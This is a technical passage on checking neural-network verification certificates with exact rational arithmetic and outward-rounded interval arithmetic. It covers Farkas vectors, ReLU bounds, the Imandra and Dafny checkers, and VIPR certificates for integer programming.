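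*Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices* (2007) extends the correction to a wider class of optimisation problems and notes that the input data may be intervals. The bound then holds for every problem within those intervals. A checker can therefore enter a number like 8/255 as a narrow interval instead of deciding which way to round it.

The correction matters more with recent first-order solvers, which avoid solving linear systems and run well on graphics processors but rarely satisfy the equality conditions exactly when they stop. *First-Order Primal-Dual Repairs for Scalable Branch and Bound* (Pivi, Liu and Lodi, 2026) gives two ways to get a valid bound from such a solution. One recomputes a group of multipliers so that the equality holds. The other keeps the multipliers and subtracts the largest error the violation could cause over a bounded set containing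 every feasible point, which is the idea behind the sign test. Either bound is valid no matter when the solver stops, and under mild conditions the loss shrinks at least as fast as the solver's own error. These guarantees assume real arithmetic, so a checker would still have to evaluate the bound in fractions or with outward rounding.

Proof assistants can also handle this step. *A proof of the dodecahedral conjecture* uses several hundred linear programs to settle a question about packing equal spheres. Commercial software solved them but returned imprecise multipliers, so the proof uses known lower and upper bounds on the variables to obtain rigorous results. Steven Obua proved the lemma behind this correction in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

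The program that produces a certificate can also help by leaving room for rounding. *Some algorithms arising in the proof of the Kepler conjecture* describes choosing the multipliers that make the tightest inequality hold by the largest margin, so that interval arithmetic can easily confirm it. A neural network verifier can do the same if it measures the margin relative to the size of the terms. Multiplying a whole Farkas vector by 1,000 turns −1.993 into −1,993, but it also enlarges the rounding errors by about the same factor.

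### An upper line for ReLU without division

Certificates based on linear bounds, and many Farkas certificates, need a line above each ReLU whose input can have either sign. If the input b ranges over [l, u], the tightest such line passes through (l, 0) and (u, u) and has slope u / (u − l). Gokavarapu's rules use this slope exactly. With fractions, the division brings new denominators into every layer, and the numerators and denominators grow. In binary arithmetic, the quotient usually has to be rounded, and the rounded line may no longer lie above the ReLU.

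For l = −1 and u = 2, the tightest upper line is 2/3·(b + 1). If the verifier rounds the slope down to 21/32 and writes the line as 21/32·(b + 1), the line reaches only 63/32 at b = 2, where the ReLU equals 2. A checker that used this line as an upper bound could accept a false claim.

The checker can avoid the division by letting the verifier propose any slope s and computing the intercept itself:

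t = max(−s·l, (1 − s)·u).

The line s·b + t is never below ReLU(b) on [l, u] because t is at least as large as the difference ReLU(b) − s·b throughout the interval. ReLU is convex, and subtracting a linear term preserves convexity, so the difference is largest at one of the endpoints. At b = l, where l < 0, it equals −s·l, and at b = u, where u > 0, it equals (1 − s)·u. The intercept t is at least as large as both.

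With l = −1 and u = 2, different slopes cost the following:

| Slope s | Intercept t | Largest gap above the tightest line |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 (exact) | 2/3 | 0 |
| 11/16 | 11/16 | 1/16, at b = 2 |
| 21/32 | 11/16 | 1/32, at b = −1 |
| 11184811 / 2^24 (nearest binary32) | the same as s | 2^-24, at b = 2 |

For s between 0 and 1, the largest gap is (u − l) times the distance between s and the exact slope. A slope with only four significant bits, such as 11/16, gives a usable line, and a binary32 slope loses almost no tightness. The final bound loosens by at most the sum of these gaps, each multiplied by the absolute value of its neuron's coefficient. The line is valid for any slope, so the verifier can also choose s for other reasons.

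The proof never uses the condition that s lies between 0 and 1, so the checker doesn't have to test the slope. Slopes above 1 give a line that is nowhere better than the one for s = 1, and negative slopes give one that is nowhere better than the one for s = 0, but all of these lines are valid. The same formula also covers neurons that are always active or always inactive, if the verifier proposes s = 1 or s = 0 respectively. It needs no special case for l = u, where the usual formula divides by zero. An auditor therefore has one rule to read, and a proof in Lean or Rocq has fewer side conditions. An interval checker must round the products and the subtraction so that t is never below its exact value, since raising the line keeps it valid.

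For the lower line, α·b, the checker does have to confirm that α lies between 0 and 1. If α were above 1, the line would exceed the ReLU for positive b, and if α were negative, it would exceed the ReLU for negative b.

Multiplying out removes other divisions, though it makes the coefficients somewhat larger. The certificate can keep the tightest upper line itself as (u − l)·z ≤ u·(b − l), where z is the ReLU's output, and the checker uses it as an ordinary row. An average over nine values becomes 9·y = x1 + … + x9.

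### Activations that have no rational values

Rational arithmetic can evaluate a ReLU exactly, but not most smooth activations. The exponential, sigmoid and tanh of any nonzero rational number are irrational. Isac and colleagues left sigmoid and tanh for future work, and Gokavarapu's certificates also cover only piecewise-linear functions. For a network with such activations, even a checker that works entirely in rational numbers needs enclosures, which are pairs of rational numbers with a proof that the true value lies between them.

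The sigmoid function e^x / (1 + e^x) at x = 1 is an example. The series for e begins 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24 = 65/24. The remaining terms are positive and add up to less than 1/96, so e lies between 65/24 and 261/96. Suppose the certificate claims that the sigmoid of 1 lies between 0.73 and 0.7311. Since e / (1 + e) increases with e, the checker can test the lower claim with the lower bound on e and the upper claim with the upper bound. After multiplying out the denominators, it needs 0.73 × 89 ≤ 65 and 0.7311 × 357 ≥ 261. The products are 64.97 and 261.0027, so both claims pass, using only multiplication and comparison. A tighter claim could need more terms of the series.

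Linear bounds also need lines above and below the curve over a whole range. On a range of positive inputs, tanh bends downward, so its tangent at any point p lies above it. The tangent's slope, 1 − tanh²(p), is irrational, but the checker can enclose it using the enclosure of tanh(p). The verifier again proposes a rational slope s. The tangent minus s·x is a straight line, so its largest value is at one end of the range. The checker computes the value at both ends and uses the larger, rounded up, as the intercept. Ranges that include both signs take more work because tanh bends upward below 0 and downward above it.

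The enclosures can come from outside the checker. George and colleagues allow programs in the style of Arb and FLINT, libraries that compute functions with rigorous error bounds, to supply them to TorchLean. Someone has to verify the enclosures or trust the library that produced them. Once the lines have rational coefficients, the rest of the leaf is the same as for ReLU, and the equality form works again in fractions. But no finite enclosure can prove a bound that the network reaches exactly at an irrational value of tanh, unless a separate argument shows that the two quantities are equal.

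### Integer certificates and sparse certificates

Gokavarapu also proposes a normal form for certificates. The producer multiplies the vector by a positive integer that clears all denominators, divides by the greatest common divisor of the entries, and stores only the nonzero entries. Scaling by a positive number does not change whether a Farkas vector is valid. The altered toy vector becomes (−2001, 1000, 0, −1999, 0), and the total becomes −1,993. If the constraint rows are integers too, the checker needs no fractions. Rows from a network file convert easily, since their denominators are powers of two.

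The integers may be long. A verifier that stores 2.001 and 1.999 in binary64 exports nearby dyadic rationals, and clearing their denominators can require multiplying by 2^52, which gives entries of about 16 digits. CheckEntail requires yᵀA to equal c exactly, so scaling y also requires scaling c and τ. In the two-neuron example, the multipliers (1/4, 1/4, 1, 1) become (1, 1, 4, 4), and the target z1 + z2 ≤ 1/2 becomes 4·z1 + 4·z2 ≤ 2.

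If a system of inequalities in d variables has no solution, a Farkas certificate with at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers can prove it, however many inequalities there are. Gokavarapu shows this by scaling the multipliers to sum to 1 and minimizing yᵀb. The conditions yᵀA = 0 and the fixed sum make d + 1 equations, and a solution at a corner of the allowed set has no more positive entries than there are equations.

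The toy leaf has 7 variables, so it needs at most 8 multipliers for its 24 rows of equations and bounds. The certificate above uses 6. The saving is modest for real networks because d counts hidden neurons as well as inputs. Each ReLU contributes its input and its output, so a network with 5 inputs, 300 ReLUs and 5 outputs has 610 variables. Its limit is 611 multipliers per leaf, roughly the number of equations. The limit helps mostly when a verifier has added many extra inequalities.

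A vector with few entries can also have long ones, because the entries at a corner are ratios of determinants and may have thousands of digits when there are hundreds of variables. Gokavarapu suggests solving the problem numerically and converting the answer to fractions, but if each floating-point number is converted to its exact value, the columns almost but not exactly cancel, as in the altered leaf. The equality test then needs a further step to find the exact vector, while the sign test can use the rounded one directly.

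*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) builds these certificates into a design for a whole verifier. One of its rules combines the results of a split. If an output is at most β1 on one half of a region and at most β2 on the other, it is at most the larger of the two on the whole region. Checking this step takes only a comparison, so either arithmetic can do it. The paper says such bounds can be reused anywhere in the search, which is correct in its example because the region is the entire input domain. For a smaller region, the checker must allow the bound only in leaves inside that region, or it could accept a false claim.

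The paper also states that checking a certificate takes time proportional to the number of nonzero entries in the constraint matrix and the length of the fractions. The proof counts one pass over the matrix but does not analyse how the fractions lengthen as the checker adds them. Neither of Gokavarapu's papers reports timings, and the second comes without software, so the speed of these checks on real networks is still unknown.

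## Checking in exact rational numbers

A checker that uses rational arithmetic computes exactly what the formulas define, so a proof about the formulas also covers the program's arithmetic. However, the numerators and denominators can get longer at every step, which takes more time and memory.

### Fractions and powers of two

A program stores a fraction as two integers, a numerator and a positive denominator. Processors multiply integers of up to 64 bits directly. A library such as GMP stores a longer integer as a list of 64-bit words and works through them much as people work through digits on paper.

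To add 5/6 and 3/10, the program computes (5·10 + 3·6) / (6·10) = 68/60. It then divides both numbers by their greatest common divisor, 4, to get 17/15. Euclid's algorithm finds this divisor by repeated division: 68 divided by 60 leaves 8, 60 divided by 8 leaves 4, and 8 divided by 4 leaves 0. For long random numbers, the algorithm takes about 0.6 divisions per bit, so reducing a fraction of two 100-bit integers takes around 60 divisions, much more work than the addition.

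If a program never reduces fractions to lowest terms, their denominators can grow quickly. Adding 1/4 and 1/4 then gives 8/16, and adding another 1/4 gives 48/64. After 256 quarters, the denominator is 4^256, which has 513 bits, although the sum is just 64.

Dyadic rationals need none of this. The program stores each one as an integer and an exponent. To add 3/8 and 5/32, it shifts the 3 left by two places to get 12/32, and the sum is 17/32. To multiply them, it multiplies 3 by 5 and adds the exponents to get 15/2^8. The numerator and denominator can share only factors of two, which a shift removes. The program can also leave these factors in, because the exponent of a sum is never larger than the largest exponent among its terms.

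| Operation | General fractions | Dyadic rationals |
|---|---|---|
| Add | 3 multiplications, 1 addition, 1 greatest common divisor, 2 divisions | 1 shift, 1 addition |
| Multiply | 2 multiplications, 1 greatest common divisor, 2 divisions | 1 multiplication, 1 addition of exponents |
| Compare | 2 multiplications, 1 comparison | 1 shift, 1 comparison |

Libraries have shortcuts for general fractions, but they still have to compute common divisors.

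Multiplying an m-word number by an n-word number with the pencil-and-paper method takes m·n word multiplications. In a checker, one factor is usually a weight with 24 significant bits, so the time is proportional to the length of the other factor. If both factors are long, the time grows with the square of their length, or somewhat more slowly with the methods that libraries use for numbers thousands of bits long.

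By a rough estimate, exact checking is slow but practical for networks the size of ACAS Xu, as long as the numbers stay short. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and about 13,000 weights, and Marabou's proof trees for these networks have about 13,000 leaves on average. A checker that uses every weight once at every leaf does about 170 million multiplications per tree. This takes 17 seconds in exact arithmetic and 0.2 seconds in floating point, assuming that a multiplication and addition together take 100 nanoseconds in exact arithmetic on numbers of a few words, including memory management, and one nanosecond in floating point.

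### How long the numbers get

The figures below are calculated worst cases. They assume that each layer has 256 neurons and that every nonzero weight is a binary32 number with absolute value between 2^-20 and 1. A binary32 weight has 24 significant bits, and for weights just above 2^-20 the last bit represents 2^-43, so every weight is an integer multiple of 2^-43.

A bound that is a multiple of 2^-p and at most 2^q in absolute value needs about p + q bits. Its product with a weight is a multiple of 2^-(p+43) and still at most 2^q in absolute value. Adding 256 such products can make the result 2^8 times larger, so the new bound needs about p + q + 43 + 8 bits, 51 more per layer. Of these, 24 come from the digits of a weight, 19 from aligning weights of different sizes, and 8 from the addition.

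This growth is manageable. If the input bounds are 0 and 1, an exact bound after ten layers has at most about 510 bits, which fit in eight 64-bit words. Very small weights increase the growth. For example, one weight of 10⁻¹² in each layer raises it to 71 bits per layer, because the weight's last bit represents 2^-63. The smallest positive binary32 number is 2^-149, so growth cannot exceed about 157 bits per layer for weights up to 1.

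The exact slope u / (u − l) of a ReLU's upper line does not have a power-of-two denominator. In the first layer, l and u are multiples of 2^-43, and this factor cancels to leave a ratio of two integers of about 50 bits each. Different neurons have largely unrelated denominators, and a bound in the second layer sums as many as 256 terms with these slopes, so its common denominator can reach 256 × 50 = 12,800 bits.

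The second layer's ranges share this long denominator, which cancels when the checker forms the next slopes. But the numerators are about as long, and each new slope has one of them as its denominator. A single bound in the third layer can then need 256 × 12,800 bits, or about 3.3 million bits (400 kilobytes), and one in the fourth layer can need 105 megabytes.

Real networks would not quite reach these lengths, because the denominators share some factors and only neurons whose input can have either sign need such a slope. With 26 of these neurons in each layer, about a tenth of the layer, the lengths are 1,300 bits, then 33,800, then 880,000, which is still far too long for a deep network.

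Short slopes solve the problem because the common denominator of many powers of two is the largest of them. The verifier can propose each slope as a multiple of 2^-8, and the checker computes the intercept without dividing, as described in the previous section. Each slope then adds 8 bits, so a bound grows by 59 bits per layer instead of 51.

| Layer | Plain interval bounds, no slopes | Slopes with 8 binary places | Exact slopes |
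|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 bits | 51 bits | 51 bits |
| 2 | 102 | 110 | about 12,800 |
| 3 | 153 | 169 | about 3.3 million |
| 4 | 204 | 228 | about 839 million |

Rounding a slope to 8 binary places changes it by at most 1/512, so the line rises by at most (u − l)/512. With 16 places, the line rises by at most (u − l)/131,072, and each layer adds 67 bits to a bound.

Farkas vectors cause less growth, because the sign test multiplies each equation once and does not pass results from layer to layer. Suppose the multipliers are binary64 numbers between 2^-20 and 1 in absolute value. They are multiples of 2^-72, so their products with weights are multiples of 2^-115, and a combined coefficient takes about two machine words. If the variables' bounds are ordinary binary32 numbers, the final total fits into 200 bits at any network depth.

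The verifier can shorten the multipliers too by rounding them, because the sign test tolerates small changes. For example, rounding the altered toy vector from the previous section, (−2.001, 1, 0, −1.999, 0), to 8 binary places gives the original (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0).

The linear checking time that Gokavarapu states is a fair estimate when all denominators are powers of two. If they are unrelated, the denominator of a running total grows with every term. After 1,000 products with 50-bit denominators it can reach 50,000 bits, so the average addition works on about 25,000 bits. Clearing the denominators beforehand, as in the normal form from the previous section, avoids this growth. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) also uses such normalisation to keep proof logs compact.

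When the checker computes the ranges of the neurons itself, layer by layer, the numbers again grow by 51 bits per layer. The certificate can prevent this by including a short bound for each neuron. The checker computes the exact bound, confirms that the short one is no tighter, and continues with the short one. The Lean checker by George and colleagues instead keeps numbers short by converting all numbers in a certificate to a fixed floating-point grid before it recomputes the bounds, so its soundness also depends on how each step rounds.

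### The Imandra checker

*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* describes an exact checker for Marabou's certificates. Imandra is a theorem prover whose programming language is a subset of OCaml, so the developers could run the checker and prove theorems about the same code. Imandra's real numbers are exact and of unlimited length.

The checker receives a query consisting of a matrix A, lists l and u of lower and upper bounds, and a list of ReLUs. A solution is a vector x with A·x = 0 that lies within the bounds and satisfies every ReLU. For each ReLU f = ReLU(b), the query also has an extra variable, aux = f − b, which is 0 when the neuron is active and positive when b is negative. With this variable, a split changes only the bounds, so the matrix stays the same throughout the tree. The active case sets aux to 0 and the lower bound of b to 0, while the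 inactive case sets f to 0 and the upper bound of b to 0.

In the toy network, the fourth equation becomes f1 − b1 − aux1 = 0. The vector (−2, 1, 0, 2, 0) then gives −2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2 − 2·aux1 = 0. If the second neuron is active, b2 is at least 0, so the left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 − 0 = −2 and cannot equal 0. The bound uses only aux1 ≥ 0 from the first neuron, which holds whether or not that neuron is active, so the tree doesn't need to split on it.

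A proof tree is either a leaf with a Farkas vector or a node with a split and two subtrees. The function check_tree processes it recursively:

- At a leaf, it combines the rows of A using the vector. It then adds suitable multiples of the bounds, written as u_j − x_j ≥ 0 and x_j − l_j ≥ 0, to cancel every variable. It accepts the leaf if all coefficients are 0 and the remaining constant is negative.
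- At a node, it confirms that the split is legitimate. A split on a ReLU must name one from the query's list. The checker also allows a split of any single variable at a value k, into x ≤ k and x ≥ k, which always covers everything.
- It then computes the new bounds for both subtrees, calls itself on each, and accepts the node only if it accepts both.

The checker chooses the multiples of the bounds itself, so this is the sign test in another form, and it tolerates imprecise multipliers.

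The soundness theorem is that if check_tree returns true for a query and a tree, the query has no solution. The proof is by induction on the structure of the tree, with two cases, and uses an induction scheme that Imandra derives from the recursion in check_tree.

The argument for a leaf is the same as for the toy example. A solution would make the combination at least 0, but the checker has confirmed that it equals a negative constant. This is one direction of Farkas' lemma, and its proof in Imandra takes nearly 200 lines, including auxiliary lemmas. The other direction, that every empty leaf has a suitable vector, matters for the verifier but is not needed for soundness.

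For a node, the developers proved that every solution of the parent query also satisfies the bounds of at least one child. If b is negative, then f = 0 and the solution fits the inactive child. Otherwise aux = 0 and it fits the active child. They proved this for each position in the vector of variables, treating the participating variables separately. By induction neither child has a solution, so the parent has none. As printed in the paper, the covering lemma mistakenly gives b an upper bound of 0 in the active child, which would exclude every positive b. The code and the printed proof correctly use a lower bound, so an auditor should read the code that Imandra checked.

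The theorem does not cover the lemmas that Marabou derives from ReLUs, such as b ≤ 5 from f ≤ 5. The checker contains code for these lemmas, but the developers have not yet proved that code sound. They describe the lemmas as key to scaling to larger queries, but turned them off in Marabou for their tests. The theorem also starts from the matrix and the bounds, not from the network file. The developers plan to extend it to full verification queries.

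The developers tested the Imandra checker on two sets of queries. The collision avoidance set ("coav") concerns a network with 137 ReLUs that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. The other set concerns a robot navigation controller with 32 ReLUs. Marabou produced proofs for 293 collision avoidance queries and 213 robot navigation queries, and the developers used the proofs smaller than 5 megabytes. The Imandra checker and Marabou's own checker, written in C++, accepted all of these.

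| | coav | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Marabou's mean time to solve a query | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| C++ checker, mean time | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker, mean time | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |
| Imandra time divided by solving time | 4.56 | 4.76 |
| Imandra time divided by C++ checking time | about 8,000 | about 900 |

The paper reports that checking takes 4.56 and 4.76 times as long as solving, so a user who does both waits 5.6 to 5.8 times as long as one who only solves the query. The factors of 8,000 and 900 compare two programs that do the same job. They follow from the published means and are approximate because the C++ times are so short.

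The Imandra checker's developers suspect that this gap comes from both exact arithmetic and the use of linked lists to store vectors and matrices. Linked lists are convenient for proofs but slow to use, since a program has to step through 99 entries to reach the hundredth. The tests do not show that exact arithmetic causes the gap, and the developers left a detailed analysis to future work.

The times suggest that exact arithmetic accounts for the smaller part of the slowdown. If it slowed every operation by the same factor, the ratio of the Imandra checker's time to the C++ program's should be similar for both sets of queries, but the ratios differ about ninefold. On the rough assumption above, a C++ program does at most about 3 million multiplications in 0.003 seconds. Exact arithmetic would need 0.3 seconds for them, while the Imandra checker took 24.64 seconds. For the robotics queries,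 the same estimate gives 3 of the 26.72 seconds the checker took.

An earlier version of the checker provides some direct evidence. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, stored vectors in two ways while using the same exact arithmetic, from OCaml's Zarith library. One version used lists, and the other used sparse vectors, which hold only the nonzero entries in a search tree. They timed both on five ACAS Xu proofs, with and without checking the lemmas. All times are in seconds:

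| Network and property | C++, with lemmas | Lists, no lemmas | Sparse, no lemmas | Lists, with lemmas | Sparse, with lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(2,9), p3 | 5.1 | 167 | 15 | 878 | 4,785 |
| N(2,9), p4 | 5.7 | 207 | 11 | 1,020 | 8,818 |
| N(3,7), p3 | 10.6 | 300 | 25 | 1,494 | 1,639 |
| N(5,7), p3 | 2.6 | 58 | 50 | 311 | 12,276 |
| N(5,9), p3 | 15.1 | 425 | 31 | 2,210 | 6,265 |

Without lemmas, sparse vectors made the checker 11 to 18 times faster on four of the five proofs, but with lemmas they made it slower on all five, by a factor of up to 39. The paper's closing remark mistakenly reverses these results. The arithmetic was the same in every case, so the choice of data structure alone can change the running time more than tenfold in either direction.

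The version with lists and lemmas took 120 to 180 times as long as the C++ checker. The sparse version, which accepted the lemmas' bounds without checking them, took about two to three times as long as the C++ checker on four proofs. Checking lemmas took about four fifths of the list version's time. If the C++ checker spends a similar share on them, exact arithmetic with sparse vectors would take about 10 to 16 times as long as C++ to do the same work on those four proofs. A wrong lemma could also lead the sparse version to a false accept, so it is useful for measuring but can't replace the full check.

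### Truncating numbers in a verified certifier

The certifier that Murray attacked with altered networks also computes in exact fractions, but had to handle much faster growth in their length. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) describe writing it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny compiles real numbers to fractions of unlimited length.

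The certifier first computes its Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the network's scores can change. This requires an upper bound on the operator norm of each weight matrix M, the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector. The program uses Gram iteration, which repeatedly replaces M with MᵀM and so squares the operator norm each time. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is never smaller than the operator norm and gets relatively closer to it with each iteration. The program computes the Frobenius norm of the last matrix and takes one square root per iteration to get a bound for the original M.

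Each iteration multiplies entries by one another, so their length roughly doubles. For a matrix with 128 rows and columns whose entries are multiples of 2^-43, the lengths can grow from 43 bits to 93 after one iteration, 193 after two, and more than 100,000 after 11. To prevent this, the program divides the matrix by an upper bound on its Frobenius norm after each iteration and cuts every entry to 16 decimal places. Each entry is then an integer of at most 54 bits divided by 10^16, however many iterations follow.

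Truncation removes a part E of the matrix, which the program must account for. The operator norm of the full matrix is at most that of the truncated matrix plus that of E. Each entry of E is smaller than 10⁻¹⁶, so for a matrix with 128 rows and columns the correction is at most about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The program adds such a correction at every iteration, and Dafny verified that the final result is never below the true norm. Dividing by the Frobenius norm does not invalidate the bound, because the program multiplies it back in afterwards.

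The truncation barely reduced precision. With 11 iterations, the certifier proved 95.74% of the test images robust for the digit classifier, compared with 95.76% for an unverified floating-point certifier. For CIFAR-10, its share was 0.30 percentage points lower than the floating-point certifier's.

On a 2021 laptop, computing the constants took 17 minutes for the digit classifier, about 20 minutes for a clothing classifier (Fashion MNIST) and 19 hours for CIFAR-10. Most of the extra time for CIFAR-10 comes from the larger number of operations its inputs require. The matrix MᵀM for the first layer has one row and one column per input value, and the time to multiply such matrices grows with the cube of their size. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values and Fashion MNIST images have 784, so by this estimate CIFAR-10 would take about 60 times as long as Fashion MNIST, or 20 hours. The program computes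 the constants only once per network, and certifying an output afterwards takes about 8 milliseconds.

Square roots also make fractions grow. Heron's method improves an estimate r of √x by averaging r and x/r. For √2 it produces 2, 3/2, 17/12, 577/408 and 665857/470832, with the number of digits roughly doubling at every step. Each estimate is at least the true root, so the program can stop at any point and still have a valid upper bound. The routine in the paper has no truncation, but the actual program probably shortens the fractions somewhere. In one published example, the weights are about 10⁻³⁸ and the certifier reports a Lipschitz bound of 7.28 × 10⁻¹². This is 2⁻³⁷, which the routine reaches by starting at 1 and halving 37 times, until a step is smaller than its tolerance of 10⁻¹¹. If the fractions had doubled in length each time, they would be too long to fit in memory.

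Exact arithmetic prevents the rounding error in this example. Because of floating-point rounding, the unverified certifier by Leino and colleagues computed a Lipschitz bound of 0 for these tiny weights, and so declared every output robust at every radius. Tobler and colleagues found two more flaws in the certifier that exact arithmetic would not have fixed. It certified any output whose scores were all equal. To avoid dividing by zero, it also added 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length before dividing by it, which made the Lipschitz constants too small for layers with small weights. By rescaling the weights of a digit classifier, they made the certifier report that 98.42% of test images were correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58, but they found counterexamples for 8,682 of the 10,000 images. The proof in Dafny rules out both flaws because it covers the whole program, not just its arithmetic.

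As a possible way to make the certifier faster, they suggest compiling Dafny's real numbers to sound interval arithmetic instead of fractions.

### Certificates for integer programming

Exact checkers have a longer history in integer programming, where solvers also search a tree and discard leaves. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2016) introduced a certificate format called VIPR, which flattens the tree into a list of inequalities, each with a reason, so that the checker can check them in order.

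One example is to find integers x1 and x2 with 2·x1 + 3·x2 ≥ 1, 3·x1 − 4·x2 ≤ 2 and −x1 + 6·x2 ≤ 3. No such integers exist. The certificate assumes x1 ≥ 1 in one branch. Adding 3/4 times this assumption to −1/4 times the second constraint gives x2 ≥ 1/4, and since x2 is an integer, x2 ≥ 1. Adding −1/3 times the second constraint, −1 times the third and 14/3 times x2 ≥ 1 gives 0 ≥ 1, so this branch is empty. The other branch, x1 ≤ 0, ends in the same contradiction. Since every integer satisfies x1 ≤ 0 or x1 ≥ 1, a rule called unsplitting combines the two results to derive 0 ≥ 1 without either assumption. The checker tracks which assumptions each inequality depends on.

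The reference checker, viprchk, is a C++ program that uses GMP fractions and never rounds them to shorter ones. The certificate records where each derived inequality is last used, so the checker can delete it after that point and hold fewer fractions in memory. A separate program, viprttn, removes inequalities that the final result does not depend on and reorders the rest to reduce peak memory. A checker for neural network certificates could apply both ideas to lemmas.

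Rounding x2 ≥ 1/4 to x2 ≥ 1 also shortens the bound, but it is valid only because x2 is an integer. A neuron's value is not restricted to integers, so a neural network checker can shorten a bound only by weakening it slightly, which loses some margin.

VIPR uses the equality form, so the solver must supply multipliers that produce the stated inequality exactly. Cheung and colleagues extended the exact version of SCIP to write certificates. To prove a leaf empty, exact SCIP has to get its Farkas vector from an exact linear programming solver. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* describes how exact SCIP calls that solver as rarely as possible and otherwise uses floating-point arithmetic with safe corrections.

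Wood, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates*, built a VIPR checker that translates the whole certificate into one logical formula about integers and real numbers and passes it to a general-purpose solver for such formulas. They proved in Why3, a program verification platform, that the formula is equivalent to the validity of the certificate. The solver does the fraction arithmetic, so the checker needs no code for it, but users must then trust the solver, which is a much larger program than viprchk. The Why3 proof covers the logic but not yet the code that runs, and they name extracting a safe checker from the proof as future work.

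## Checking with hardware interval arithmetic

Binary64 is more precise than binary32, but it can still cause false accepts. Suppose the last step of a leaf check adds 2^53, 1, −2^53 and −1 in that order and accepts if the total is below 0. The exact total is 0, but 2^53 + 1 needs 54 bits and the processor rounds it to 2^53. The computed total is then −1, so the checker accepts.

With outward rounding, the lower running totals are 2^53, 0 and −1, and the upper running totals are 2^53 + 2, 2 and 1. The final interval is [−1, 1], so the checker rejects the certificate.

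The floating-point unit computes the interval endpoints directly. The hard part is making it round each endpoint outward and confirming that it did.

### Rounding each end

IEEE 754 has four main rounding directions: to nearest (the default), up, down and toward zero. For addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root, the processor must return the exact result rounded once. Rounding up returns the smallest number in the format that is not below the exact result. *Interval Semantics for Standard Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2008) proves that for two finite numbers this is exactly the upper endpoint required by interval arithmetic, and that rounding down gives the lower endpoint.

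Write RD(x) for x rounded down and RU(x) for x rounded up. The rules for intervals are then:

| Operation | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| [a, b] + [c, d] | RD(a + c) | RU(b + d) |
| [a, b] − [c, d] | RD(a − d) | RU(b − c) |
| w · [a, b], if w ≥ 0 | RD(w·a) | RU(w·b) |
| w · [a, b], if w < 0 | RD(w·b) | RU(w·a) |
| [a, b] × [c, d] | smallest of RD(a·c), RD(a·d), RD(b·c), RD(b·d) | largest of RU(a·c), RU(a·d), RU(b·c), RU(b·d) |

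To bound an inner product, the checker starts from [0, 0], multiplies each interval by its weight and adds the result to the running total. For −2·x1 + 2·x2 in the toy network, where x1 lies in [2, 3] and x2 in [−1, 1], the products are [−6, −4] and [−2, 2], and the total is [−8, −2]. The checker rounds every product and partial sum down for the lower endpoint and up for the upper endpoint, because rounding even one of them to nearest can make the bound invalid.

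In the sign test for a Farkas vector, the checker computes both ends of each combined coefficient's interval, because the coefficients are later multiplied by bounds of either sign. It computes only the upper end of the total T. For each variable, it adds to T the largest of the four products of the coefficient's ends and the variable's bounds, rounding every product and sum up.

### Five ways to round outward

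The most direct way to round outward is to change the processor's rounding mode, which C programs do with the function fesetround. *RLibm-MultiRound* (2025) reports that on x86-64, fesetround checks that the requested mode is valid and then sets it twice, once for the older x87 floating-point unit and once for the SSE instructions. Setting only the SSE register, MXCSR, takes 15 cycles on average, which is slow compared with a single addition. *Numerical Reproducibility and Parallel Computations* (Revol and Théveny, 2013) reports a slowdown of 10 to 100 times on machines where a mode change forces the processor to empty its pipeline.

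A checker can avoid most of this overhead by switching rounding modes rarely. GNU's *Rounding Control*, part of a manual for the C language, shows how to write an interval addition with two mode changes instead of the three it seems to need. A checker can reduce switching much further by computing all the lower endpoints of a leaf in one pass and all the upper endpoints in another. For an ACAS Xu network, which has 13,000 weights, the two switches then take about 30 cycles, while the passes perform tens of thousands of arithmetic operations.

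A checker can also set the rounding mode to upward just once, because RD(x) = −RU(−x). It stores each interval [a, b] as the pair (−a, b) and rounds both numbers up. To add two intervals, it adds their pairs. To multiply by a weight w ≥ 0, it multiplies both numbers by w, and for a negative weight it swaps them and multiplies both by −w. In the opening example, the lower side adds −2^53, −1, 2^53 and 1. Rounded up, −2^53 − 1 gives −2^53, and the next sums are 0 and 1, so the lower end is −1, as before. *Internal versus external balancing in the evaluation of graph-based number types* (2019) estimates that operations with such negations take about twice as long as plain ones, while switching the mode can make a single operation 100 times slower.

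Many programs leave the rounding mode at nearest and widen each result afterwards. Rounding to nearest returns either the exact result or a number next to it, so the exact result always lies between the two neighbours of the computed one. For 2^53 + 1 the processor returns 2^53, whose neighbours are 2^53 − 1 and 2^53 + 2. Continuing in this way gives a final interval of about [−2, 1], which is wider than [−1, 1] because the method widens every result, even those that were already exact. The 2019 paper also reports a slowdown of up to 100 times for stepping to the neighbour, but a good implementation should do much better, because the step only adds or subtracts 1 in the number's bit pattern, with some care for signs and zero.

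A refinement computes the rounding error. For s = a + b rounded to nearest, let t = s − a. Then e = (a − (s − t)) + (b − t) is the exact error of the addition, as long as nothing overflows. For a = 2^53 and b = 1, this gives s = 2^53, t = 0 and e = 1. Since e is positive, the exact sum lies above s, so the checker keeps s as the lower end and steps up to the next floating-point number only for the upper end. This gives the same ends as directed rounding and takes six operations per addition. Revol and Théveny warn that libraries built on this technique give meaningless results in any rounding mode other than nearest.

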